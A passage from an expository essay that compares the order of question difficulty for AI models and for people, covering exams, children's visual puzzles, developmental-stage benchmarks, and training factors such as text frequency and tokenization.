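Newer studies compare models with real test results item by item. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, used more than 1,000 multiple-choice questions. About half came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the survey of American pupils, and the rest from Cambridge reading tests for learners of English. For each of 18 open models, they correlated the probability the model assigned to the right answer with the share of students who chose it.

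This method can detect differences in difficulty even between questions the model gets right, because the model may be more confident about one than another. The correlations were still low. The highest, between 0.32 and 0.56 depending on the model, were for the reading questions for intermediate learners of English. For some fourth-grade history questions, several models were more confident on the items that pupils found harder. This may be partly because some history questions included pictures, which the models received only as written descriptions. Säuberli and colleagues found that the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

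Competition mathematics gives similar figures. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) counted how many of eight models failed each problem and compared the counts with difficulty labels based on human data. The correlation was 0.35 on one set of 500 problems and 0.54 on another. Both are well below the correlations on college algebra, which were 0.87 for GPT-3.5 and 0.78 for GPT-4, so the close match between model and human difficulty there doesn't seem to carry over to other kinds of problem.

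The largest comparison with student results uses Germany's medical licensing exams. For *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) worked with the institute that sets the exams to obtain 7,485 questions, with results from 119,878 sittings. Memorised answers probably explain little of the result, because the questions aren't freely available online and models did no worse on exams held after their training data ended.

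On questions without pictures, the correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.32 on the first exam, which students take after their second year, and 0.33 on the second, which they take after their fifth. The first exam had 128 such questions that no more than 30% of students got right. Students averaged 22% on these, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. GPT-5.4 got 127 of them right, and it missed about 15 of the other 3,099 questions, all of which were easier for students.

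The questions that models fail do, however, tend to be harder for students. Cirkel and colleagues listed 93 questions on the first exam that at least two of the best models had failed. Of these, 12 were also among the 128 that most students failed, compared with about four expected if the two lists were unrelated. Students averaged 56% on the 93 questions and 71% on the whole set. The order of difficulty for students therefore gives some indication of where the models fail, but 81 of the 93 questions were not among those that most students failed.

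Pictures changed the order of difficulty much more for models than for students. On the first exam, students made 1.24 times as many errors on questions with pictures as on those without. Claude Opus 4.6 made 23.5 times as many, getting 99.3% right without pictures and 82.5% with them. We would expect a student who can answer the hardest text-only questions to manage an average question with a diagram from the same course, but Claude Opus 4.6 often got such questions wrong.

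Models aren't very good at predicting which questions students will find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked them to estimate the difficulty of questions from four exams that students had already taken. GPT-4.1's estimates had an average correlation of 0.44 with the students' results, and those from the more capable GPT-5 had 0.34. These estimates are about students, so they don't show which questions the models themselves would fail.

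### Whether stronger models are more orderly

Stronger models are less likely to fail an easy question after solving a hard one. On ConsisEval's programming questions, the rank correlation between accuracy on the hard questions and this consistency was 0.80. But a model that solves nearly everything can't make many Guttman errors, even if its few mistakes fall at random. Researchers have to correct for this ceiling effect before they can say that stronger models' mistakes follow the order of difficulty more closely.

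Yang and colleagues used a relative score to correct for this. A model gets 0% if its consistency is no higher than its accuracy on the easy questions, and 100% if its consistency is as high as they would expect from the most orderly model of similar ability. On the programming questions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 34.8%, while the much weaker Llama-2-70B scored 81.5%.

Another way is to look only at pairs in which a model solved one question and failed the other, and to see how often it was the harder one that the model solved. If mistakes had nothing to do with difficulty, this would happen half the time. Under the Rasch model, the test taker's ability cancels out:

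P(solves only the harder) / P(solves only the easier) = exp(difficulty of the easier − difficulty of the harder)

If a model improved while still fitting a Rasch scale, there would be fewer and fewer pairs of questions in which it solved the harder one but failed the easier one. Among pairs in which it solved only one question, though, the share in which it solved the harder one would stay about the same.

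The table gives this share for three tests, calculated from the published accuracies. For the Dutch puzzles in *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026), the harder items are the 43 that none of three people solved, and the easier ones are the 57 that all three solved. For the second German medical exam, the harder items are the 197 written questions that at most 30% of students answered correctly, and the easier ones are all the others.

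| Test taker | Test | Harder items solved | Easier items solved | Share of one-sided pairs in which the harder item was solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ConsisEval mathematics | 5% | 34% | 6% |
| Llama-2-70B | ConsisEval mathematics | 23% | 71% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | ConsisEval mathematics | 66% | 87% | 18% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | ConsisEval mathematics | 93% | 96% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | Dutch puzzles | 32% | 78% | 12% |
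| GPT-5.6 Sol | Dutch puzzles | 73% | 95% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | German medical exam | 96% | 98% | 31% |
| Students | German medical exam | 19% | 78% | about 6% |

The difficulty gaps differ between the three tests, so figures are comparable only within the same test. On ConsisEval, the share rises from 6% for the weakest model in the table to 32% for the strongest. GPT-4 Turbo failed few easy questions, but its failures depended less on difficulty than the Llama models' failures did.

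Part of this rise may come from flawed questions. When a model solves nearly everything, ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys account for a larger share of its remaining failures, and these flaws can affect easy questions as much as hard ones. The pairs with the widest gaps in difficulty may also drop out of the calculation once a model can solve both questions. But the table does not support the idea that stronger models on ConsisEval are more orderly after accounting for the ceiling effect.

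The Dutch puzzles show the ceiling effect most clearly. Each puzzle gives three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word. For example, *advocaat* is a lawyer, a drink similar to eggnog and a football coach's surname. The table below also includes the puzzles that some of the three people solved. Van Noord and Voors averaged each model's accuracy over all six orders of the clues.

| People who solved the puzzle | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
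|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 6.4% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 31.8% | 45.4% | 62.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

Both GPT models follow the average order, while Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, solves too few puzzles to show a clear one. Human difficulty seems to matter about as much to GPT-5.6 Sol as to the older GPT-4o, since both have a share of 12% in the earlier table. The gap between the first and last columns is 46 percentage points for GPT-4o and only 23 for GPT-5.6 Sol because the newer model is better at all the puzzles and its accuracy on the easiest ones had little room to grow. Turning off its reasoning reduces its overall accuracy from 88.8% to 69.9%, but the share stays at about 11%.

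The models improved a great deal on these puzzles in twenty months without becoming more or less orderly. With 200 puzzles and three people per puzzle, moderate changes in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

GPT-5.4's 31% on the medical exam is about five times the students' figure. The comparison favours the students, because their own results determined which questions counted as hard. The students' figure is also an average, and some individuals will have been much less orderly. The model's figure rests on 64 failures, eight of them on the hardest questions. Cirkel and colleagues asked each question only once, so some of those failures may be random slips. Still, the same calculation gives 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 29% for Claude Opus 4.6, so the result isn't peculiar to one company's model.

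This may hardly matter to someone who wants to know whether GPT-5.4 can answer a particular exam question. It will answer an easier written question correctly about 98% of the time, but that is because it passes nearly everything on the exam, so seeing it pass a hard question first adds almost no information. A high pass rate on medical questions also isn't evidence about tasks the exam didn't include.

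Person-fit statistics show disorder in the answers of individual models that score well below the maximum. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a method they called MedIRT to test 71 models on 1,100 medical questions across 11 topics. They estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so the study can't show whether questions that are harder for people are also harder for the models. They also dropped 455 questions whose results didn't vary with those of other questions on the same topic, much as Terman dropped items that didn't track a child's overall result. Both choices should make the answers look more orderly.

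Even so, many models did better on one group of questions than on an easier group. OpenAI's codex-mini, which ranked third, got 88.5% of the easiest questions right and 98.1% of the next easiest. GPT-5, which ranked first, did steadily worse as the questions got harder. Answer patterns that did not fit the scale were most common among the weakest models but occurred at every level of ability. Some failures on easy questions may be formatting errors, because the models had to reply with a single letter and the scoring program could reject other replies.

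Size made little difference in the study by Säuberli and colleagues either. Their models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the larger ones didn't follow the students' order more closely. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and they are older than those in the medical and Dutch studies.

### Accuracy by school grade

Recent studies have sorted models' results by school grade, which seems the most direct way to find out whether a model has a grade level. Scores fell as the grade rose in some cases, stayed flat in others, and in others didn't follow grade order. "Fifth-grade level" would be a fair summary of a model that passed nearly everything up to fifth grade and much less after that.

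*BanglaMATH* (2025) tested five models on Bengali word problems for grades 6, 7 and 8, and all five did worse as the grade rose. Llama 4 did well on grade 6 but struggled with grades 7 and 8, and Grok 3 stayed above 70% until grade 8. DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were above 80% in all three grades. These averages aren't enough to place Llama 4 at a sixth-grade level in Bengali mathematics, because they don't show whether it could solve the sixth-grade problems that lead up to the eighth-grade problems it got right.

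*ArSciKids* (2026), which covers primary-school science in Arabic, reports similar scores across grades. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored between 96.2% and 97.7% in each of three grade ranges. Scores this high show that the model can answer most questions of this kind at primary level, but not how much harder the questions would have to be before it started to fail.

A model can also score higher on material that schools teach later. In *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), the small model Qwen3 4B got 97.4% on advanced probability and statistics but 78.3% on eighth-grade mathematics. On eighth-grade expressions and equations, it got only 59.1%. A student who had passed the statistics course would normally have learned this material years earlier. But the two sets of questions weren't on a common scale, so the statistics questions may have been easy for their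 level.

*LittleLearner* (2026) comes closer to testing the order itself, because it labels each problem with a skill from the Common Core, the list of what most American states expect pupils to learn in each grade. It compares a model trained on text filtered to control what it could learn with one trained on unfiltered text. Both models did better on fourth-grade multiplication than on its fifth-grade extension, as pupils would. But on longer chains of skills, where each skill is a prerequisite for the next, neither model's accuracy followed the curriculum. At grade 7, the model trained on filtered text did worse on plain decimal arithmetic problems than on word problems that needed the same arithmetic.

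## How AI models do on skills that children acquire early

A child who can work out which way a set of gears will turn learned years earlier that a toy under a blanket still exists. An age label depends on the cumulative assumption holding across abilities as different as these, as well as from one mathematics question to the next. A model with an inverted profile, better at skills people acquire late than at those they acquire early, would break the assumption at its most basic level.

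Researchers have looked for inverted profiles mainly with pictures, because many of the earliest human skills involve seeing. They have found models that do well on university exam questions and badly on puzzles from children's books. But how inverted a model's profile looks depends on how researchers order the abilities and how they present the images to the model.

### Twelve abilities in developmental order

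The broadest comparison comes from Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions about images and videos. It covers 12 abilities, and they assigned each one to one of Piaget's stages of development. In a question on object permanence, for example, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and moves the cups around, and the AI model has to say where the ball is. The questions on perspective taking build on a task in which Piaget asked children what a model of three mountains looked like from another seat.

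Li and colleagues tested 230 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for adults and for two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's reasoning model QVQ-72B.

| Stage | Ability | Adults | GPT-4o | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor (birth to about 2) | Seeing where one object ends and another begins | 86 | 87 | 83 |
| | Continuity of partly hidden objects | 79 | 63 | 65 |
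| | Object permanence | 88 | 53 | 53 |
| | Positions and distances in space | 76 | 68 | 70 |
| | Constancy of size, shape and colour | 91 | 81 | 80 |
| Concrete operational (from about 7) | Intuitive physics | 92 | 59 | 59 |
| | Perspective taking | 92 | 43 | 83 |
| | Conservation | 89 | 70 | 81 |
| | Categories and subcategories | 72 | 58 | 45 |
| Formal operational (from about 11) | Understanding intentions | 82 | 85 | 31 |
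| | Mechanical reasoning | 88 | 78 | 50 |
| | Tool use | 92 | 97 | 95 |

GPT-4o did better than the adults on tool use, but got only 53% of the object permanence questions and 43% of the perspective-taking questions right. It averaged 71% for the sensorimotor stage, 57% for the concrete operational stage and 87% for the formal operational stage. The adults' averages were nearly the same across the three stages, at 84%, 86% and 87%. So GPT-4o was strongest on the abilities that children acquire last, as in an inverted profile, but weakest on the middle ones.

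QVQ-72B had almost the same overall score as GPT-4o (68% and 69%), but its averages fell from 70% to 67% to 58% as the stages advanced, roughly as one would expect of a child. Of the 30 models for which Li and colleagues list detailed results, 23 scored higher on understanding intentions than on perspective taking, as GPT-4o did. The other seven scored at least 26 points lower on understanding intentions than on perspective taking. The paper's conclusion that models do worse on early abilities is true of the average model, but a model's total score doesn't show which of these two profiles it has.

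### The order behind the stages

Whether GPT-4o's profile counts as inverted depends heavily on where Li and colleagues placed tool use and understanding intentions. They put both in the last stage, on the grounds that children fully understand other people's intentions only at about 12. But toddlers eat with spoons, and the paper's own example of understanding an intention is seeing that someone who reaches for a cup wants to drink. If both abilities moved to the first stage, GPT-4o would average 76% there, and the last stage would contain only mechanical reasoning, at 78%. The two stages would then be nearly level, with the middle one still far behind.

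Li and colleagues also deliberately made the questions harder than the tasks psychologists give young children, because the models know more than most adults. As a result, the adults failed about 12% of the object permanence questions and the same share of the mechanical reasoning questions, so a model that does better on mechanical reasoning isn't failing the easier set. No children took the test, so nobody knows at what age they would pass the questions GPT-4o failed. The results are better evidence of a jagged profile, in which strengths and weaknesses are much more uneven than in people, because GPT-4o's scores differed by 25 points on two abilities that are equally hard for adults.

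Some of the scores may be too high. Li and colleagues altered the images for 45 questions so that the opposite answer became correct. Several models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original questions but worse than chance on the altered ones, so they probably relied on familiar patterns instead of the image in front of them. Other scores may be too low. Adding a short description of the relevant concept to the question raised accuracy by more than 6%, and a model that improves after such a hint already had at least part of the ability.

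### Correlations between abilities and the effect of size

Children's abilities improve together as they grow older. Li and colleagues checked whether models' abilities are similarly related by correlating the scores for each pair. Object permanence, continuity, spatial understanding, perspective taking, conservation and intuitive physics correlated only weakly with most of the later abilities. A model's score on mechanical reasoning was therefore a poor guide to whether it could keep track of a hidden ball.

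Another of their findings seems to conflict with this. Most of the 12 abilities, including the early ones, predicted how well models did on 26 public benchmarks. The exceptions were perspective taking and intuitive physics. If object permanence goes together with benchmark scores, and so does mechanical reasoning, one might expect the two abilities to go together as well. But this follows only if the correlations are strong. For any three measures A, B and C,

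r(A, C) ≥ r(A, B) × r(B, C) − √[(1 − r(A, B)²) × (1 − r(B, C)²)]

where r is the correlation between two of them. If an early and a late ability each have a correlation of 0.9 with a benchmark, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. If each has a correlation of 0.6 with it, their own correlation can be as low as −0.28. Both findings can therefore be true. Measurement error also weakens the correlation between two abilities, each of which has only about a hundred questions.

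Li and colleagues cite the link with benchmark scores as evidence that early abilities are essential for later ones. However, a company that trains a model with better data may improve its object permanence and its exam results separately. The weak correlations between stages suggest that later abilities don't depend on early ones. If mechanical reasoning depended on object permanence, models that were weak at keeping track of hidden objects would also fail at mechanical reasoning, but they often succeeded.

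Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against model size for each ability. Accuracy rose less with size for seven of the nine abilities in the first two stages than for the last-stage abilities, and larger models did worse on perspective taking. If this continued, the inversion would grow with model size. But the open models in the study had between 1 billion and 110 billion parameters and dated from early 2025 or before. Developers have changed much more than size since then. Adding reasoning made no significant difference on 10 of the 12 abilities.

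### How a pilot with 20 puzzles became a three-year-old's level

Children were tested on BabyVision, the picture puzzles behind the "three-year-old" comparison in the first section. In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) based the puzzles on textbooks for children under 12 and on standard tests of visual development. The 388 questions cover 22 kinds of task, such as finding the odd one out, following a tangled line and counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

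The children took a separate 20-question pilot version. Chen and colleagues recruited 20 children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from the same school, and gave each group 45 minutes. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview consistently scored above the three-year-olds, and it was about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

The best model Chen and colleagues tested, Gemini, did better than the average three-year-old. Their abstract nevertheless says that the leading models consistently fail tasks that even three-year-olds solve effortlessly, and The Decoder then reported that "even the best" models fail at tasks toddlers handle easily. The three-year-olds can't have found the puzzles effortless. Gemini was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds, so it scored at most about 80%, and the average three-year-old scored lower.

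The age equivalent "three years old" also rests on a very small norm table. Each question is worth five points, so Gemini trails the six-year-olds by about four questions. A model that can solve half of all such puzzles would have a standard error of about 11 points, or roughly two questions, on a random sample of 20. Many three-year-olds would also lose interest before 45 minutes were up, which would lower their average and make the models look older. Chen and colleagues warn that children elsewhere might get different results.

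The full test also includes skills that children don't acquire early. The adults got only 78% of the questions on unfolding a cube and 80% of those on finding identical figures. The models' scores varied much more, even between similar tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 83% on one kind of question about following lines and 13% on another, so a single age can't describe both results. The adults got 100% and 90% on the same two kinds of question.

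*Easy for Children, Hard for AI* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ChildBench, a set of 5,346 questions on ten tasks involving skills such as counting and spatial reasoning. Five-year-olds got 96% right. The best small model, with 7 billion parameters, got 52% even after extra training on the tasks. This is clearer evidence of a gap than the 20 puzzles, because the children were close to a perfect score. But a model of that size is far from the best available, so its score doesn't show what the strongest models can do.

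### The same models with a better view

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures on BabyVision to a "verbalization bottleneck". Models turn an image into something like a description and reason about that, but the exact curve of a line is hard to describe. The remedies they tried helped only a little. Training a small model on 1,400 similar puzzles raised its score from 13.1% to 17.9%, with no gain on visual tracking. They also gave image generators 280 of the tasks, adapted so that the answer could be drawn. The best generator got 18% right and solved none of the mazes. Chen and colleagues concluded that further progress might require a new kind of model.

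Ten months later, *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) raised scores on BabyVision by more than 25 points without changing the models or adding information to the images. A vision-language model divides an image into small squares and converts them into tokens, the units it processes. Fine detail can get lost when one token has to represent too much of it. The ResVision program measures how much fine detail an image contains and resizes the image to suit. The model can then request an enlarged copy of part of the image, which it receives together with the whole image.

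| Model | BabyVision, unaided | With resizing | With resizing and closer inspection | MMMU, unaided | MMMU, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 55.1% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 86.4% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47.2% | 70.9% | 77.8% | 84.5% | 85.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.5% | 60.1% | 68.2% | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5% | 48.5% | 59.4% | 84.3% | 85.3% |

MMMU consists of university-level questions with images, from 30 subjects. The four models scored within about two points of each other on it but more than 20 points apart on the children's puzzles, so a good result on a late skill hardly predicted the result on early ones. Resizing and inspection made little difference to MMMU scores but changed BabyVision scores so much that Kimi-K3's gap between the two tests shrank from 31 points to six.

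These changes would also have altered the ages assigned to the models. In the pilot, six-year-olds were about 20 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview. If they kept that lead on the full test, they would score about 70%. By that rough standard, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8 would both place below age six without help and above it with help. Kimi-K3's score also depended on its reasoning effort. With the same resizing and inspection, it scored 58% at the lowest level and 81% at the highest.

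This help doesn't necessarily make the test too easy. An examiner would let a child wear glasses and hold a picture up close, and wouldn't conclude from a blurred view that the child couldn't count. In an experiment that supports this comparison, Zhan and colleagues showed Qwen3.8 strips of 6 to 20 objects, each strip ten tokens wide. The model counted almost perfectly when there was less than one object per token, but it got 27% right when there was exactly one per token and none right when there were more. Yet a simple classifier could read the correct number from the same tokens every time, so the count was available to the model, but it couldn't use it when the objects were close together. An examiner could therefore conclude that Qwen3.8 can't count to 12 or that it has no problem counting, depending on whether the test used only crowded strips or only sparse ones.

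### Which early skills models still lack

AI models have nearly closed the gap with people on elementary questions in general. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got between 96% and 98% of single questions right. The questions come in groups of four similar ones, and the same five models got all four right in 86% of the groups on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on groups, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

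Such lapses can occur without a missing skill. A model that gets 97% of questions right, with mistakes scattered at random, would get all four questions in a group right about 89% of the time. But 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on questions about text and symbols, which does suggest a remaining weakness.

Models have also come close to people on some tests of basic vision. Chen and colleagues note that people score 95.7% on BLINK, a set of visual tasks that need no special knowledge. Kimi-K3 scored 84.8% unaided and 89.3% when images could be resized and inspected. On CoreCognition, GPT-4o had already matched adults at telling objects apart and judging intentions.

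Following a line is the clearest example of an early skill that models still lack. BabyVision's mazes and tangled lines, which are based on puzzles children do for fun, were among the hardest tasks for the models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) made such tasks harder. Its benchmark, ActiveVision, has 85 questions that require looking at an image repeatedly. In one, the test taker follows a rope through all its crossings and lists the labels along the way. Three adults averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per question. GPT-5.5 got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding at the time, got 3.5%.

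Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, and made each question almost a hundred times more expensive. It also scored 2.4% without seeing the images. On the three tasks that required listing steps along a path, the models usually went wrong at the first or second step and never completed a path. On counting tasks, they missed a larger share of the objects when there were more to count, much as Qwen3.8 did with crowded strips.

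Zhang and colleagues also let three AI agents write and run their own image-processing code. Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the questions this way, and the other two solved 37.6% and 24.7%. Code helped most with comparing shapes, which a program can measure. Of the 25 questions about following paths, Fable 5 solved ten, Claude Opus 4.8 three and GPT-5.5 one. None of the agents could count the loops in a tangle. Sometimes the code followed the wrong strand, and the model accepted the result even though looking at the marked image would have revealed the mistake.

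The models' ActiveVision scores can't be converted to an age, because no children took the test and many six-year-olds would probably miscount the loops too. But models with excellent results in skills people learn late, such as programming, were still very poor at a kind of task that first appears in children's puzzle books.

It is harder to tell how far models lack the everyday understanding of a scene that people use without thinking. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a benchmark for this, built with Scale AI. One question shows a long row of law books and asks whether two more would fit on the shelf. They would fit in the gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered no on each of three attempts. In late October 2026, Scale Labs listed Gemini 4 Argon in first place with 55.4% and GPT-6 Astra in second with 53.6%, a difference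 well within the margin of error. But some of the questions need adult knowledge. One requires judging whether the chains on a horse-drawn plough are bearing its weight, and another requires recognizing from open access panels that the people around an aircraft are its crew. A young child might see the gaps on the bookshelf but have no idea about the plough, so the total score doesn't show how many of the models' failures involve early skills.

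## Why training gives models a different order of difficulty

Children tend to find the same things hard because they have similar bodies, similar schooling and similar ways of working things out. Developers instead train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, then train it further by rewarding good answers. Some tasks are still easier for the model than others, but the order of difficulty may differ from the human one.

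### Which human causes act on a model

Maturation doesn't apply to models, because a model has no body and its memory doesn't grow from year to year. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, compared how children and small language models learn more than 600 common words. A word's frequency mattered far more for the models than for the children, and its concreteness affected the two in markedly different ways. Chang and Bergen take this as a sign that children learn words partly through their senses and through contact with other people.

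Models also don't learn in a school sequence. Developers don't usually hold back texts about fractions until a model can count, so it may be trained on both at the same time. Test makers chose their items by how children did on them, and nobody removed the items that models master in a different order. Abilities do correlate across models, but the CoreCognition results showed that the correlation between early and late abilities can be weak.

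People find some skills harder than others partly because some skills are parts of others. This is the cause most likely to apply to models too. But a model that has read thousands of worked fraction problems might get such problems right without having learned to add in general.

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) tested this in very small networks, using a two-layer game. On each turn, the network receives four numbers, each placed in one of five slots. The lower task is to add up the numbers in each slot. The upper task is to predict what kind of board comes next, which depends only on the total in slot 1 and on earlier boards. Tsiokos trained networks on the upper task alone, then used a linear probe, a simple formula for estimating a quantity from a network's internal activity.

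Before training, the probe could read the slot 1 total on 26% to 37% of boards, and after training on 97% to 98%. For the other four slots, the share of boards fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In a second version of the game, where any slot could matter, all five totals became readable on 88% to 95% of boards. So the networks learned the parts of the lower skill that the upper task needed. A pupil who learned this way could add the numbers that come up in fraction problems and still fail at other sums.

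Further training could also damage the lower skill. Tsiokos took three networks that added correctly in all 1,555 test cases and gave them a single training step on the upper task, after which they got only 393, 5 and 518 cases right. When Tsiokos prevented training on the upper task from changing the adding network, it stayed perfect. These were direct interventions, but on networks with about 40,000 parameters playing one invented game. Nobody knows yet whether large models lose skills in the same way.

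### How often a task and its answer occur in text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained to predict text should do better when the task is common, when the right answer is likely text and, to a lesser extent, when the question is likely text. None of these factors should matter for a task with a fixed procedure.

One of their tasks was a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A person decoding it by hand does the same work whether the shift is 12 or 13. But a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12, because people use it to hide spoilers and punchlines. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence saying that something had not been planned from the beginning when the shift was 13, but with a shift of 12 it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse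 yet."

| Task given to GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy, more common case | Accuracy, rarer case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a sentence in a cipher | The sentence to encode | 21% | 11% |

A year later the same group tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained specifically to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), o1 did almost equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks. It scored 100% when making acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% from the second. But the group suspected that the sorting task was too easy to show a difference, so they made it harder by using only words that begin with *i*. The advantage of alphabetical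 over reverse alphabetical order then came back. Accuracy also still depended on how likely the answer was. On the cipher, it ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

Models from 2026 show a similar gap in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of five obscure languages. GitHub, the main public site for code, had about 685,000 projects tagged as Python and 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck, the most common of the five.

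But these languages are also hard by design, so the gap isn't due to rarity alone. Brainfuck has eight commands and no variable names, and most human programmers would struggle with it too. A follow-up paper, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), let models run and correct their code in four of the languages. GPT-5.4 then solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. For Brainfuck, they mostly wrote Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade this, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6.

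Frequency alone doesn't explain the order of the languages in the follow-up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all 80 problems in Whitespace, which had 125 projects on GitHub, but only 12 in Brainfuck, which had 16 times as many projects. Once a model can test its code, the design of the language seems to matter more than how often it appeared in the training data.

### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

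Frequency can make an easier question harder for a model if the question looks like a famous difficult one. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* tested this with 97 well-known puzzles and "unpuzzles", versions changed just enough to make the answer obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and proving it takes some number theory. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

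The researchers also rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles, keeping the logic but changing the setting. In one, the chameleons became football fans who change allegiance whenever they meet.

| Model | Famous puzzles (97) | Unpuzzles (97) | Famous puzzles (64) | Unpuzzles (64) | Unpuzzles in a new setting (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 87% | 60% | 77% | 50% | 59% |
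| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 88% | 74% | 73% | 75% | 80% |

On the full set, every model did better on the famous puzzles than on the trivial ones. This pattern would produce many Guttman errors on a test ordered by human difficulty. GPT-4o gave a wrong answer that nearly copied the original puzzle's solution in 31 of 97 cases, and o1 did so in 22. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a similar mistake on the rabbit-breeding puzzle that leads to the Fibonacci numbers. The prompt specified that the rabbits were permanently infertile, but a reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and gave the usual answer.

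The new settings change the familiar wording but keep the logic, so they test whether the wording causes failures. All nine models tested this way improved, so some of their failures came from the resemblance to a famous puzzle. The resemblance wasn't the only cause, since GPT-4o still failed almost half of the questions in the new settings. The gap on the full set was 62 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, but only 13 for o3. On the smaller set, o3 did about equally well on both versions, so the newest models may well be less affected.

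### How the input is encoded

A language model receives text as tokens, which are chunks of letters that often occur together, not as individual letters. This is the usual explanation for why models that could write sonnets couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) asked GPT-4o how many r's there were in each of 7,790 English words, a task most ten-year-olds would find easy, and the model got 15% of them wrong.

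The tokens do not destroy the information, though. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens:

r's in the word = r's in token 1 + r's in token 2 + …

If a model receives "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", then to count the r's it only needs to have learned that these tokens contain one, zero and two. There are finitely many tokens, so a model could in principle learn the count for each. Whether it does depends on its training, and people rarely write down how a word is spelled.

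*Bolmo* (2025) reports an experiment that helps separate the effect of the encoding from that of the training data. Olmo 3, an open model, scored 56.9 on CUTE, a test of spelling and of changing letters within words. After further training on a mixture of texts, about 0.04% of which were letter exercises that used none of the test's words, it scored 72.9. A version converted to read single bytes, which in English are roughly single letters, reached 78.6 with the same data. So about three quarters of the total improvement came without any change to the encoding.

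Reading letters directly doesn't help a model with every task involving the letters in a word. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a model that reads bytes spelled 97.3% of words correctly, against 91.5% for a token-based model of similar size. But it was worse at saying whether a word contained a given letter (59.8% against 66.7%). *CharBench* (2025) found that errors in counting letters depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer split the word.

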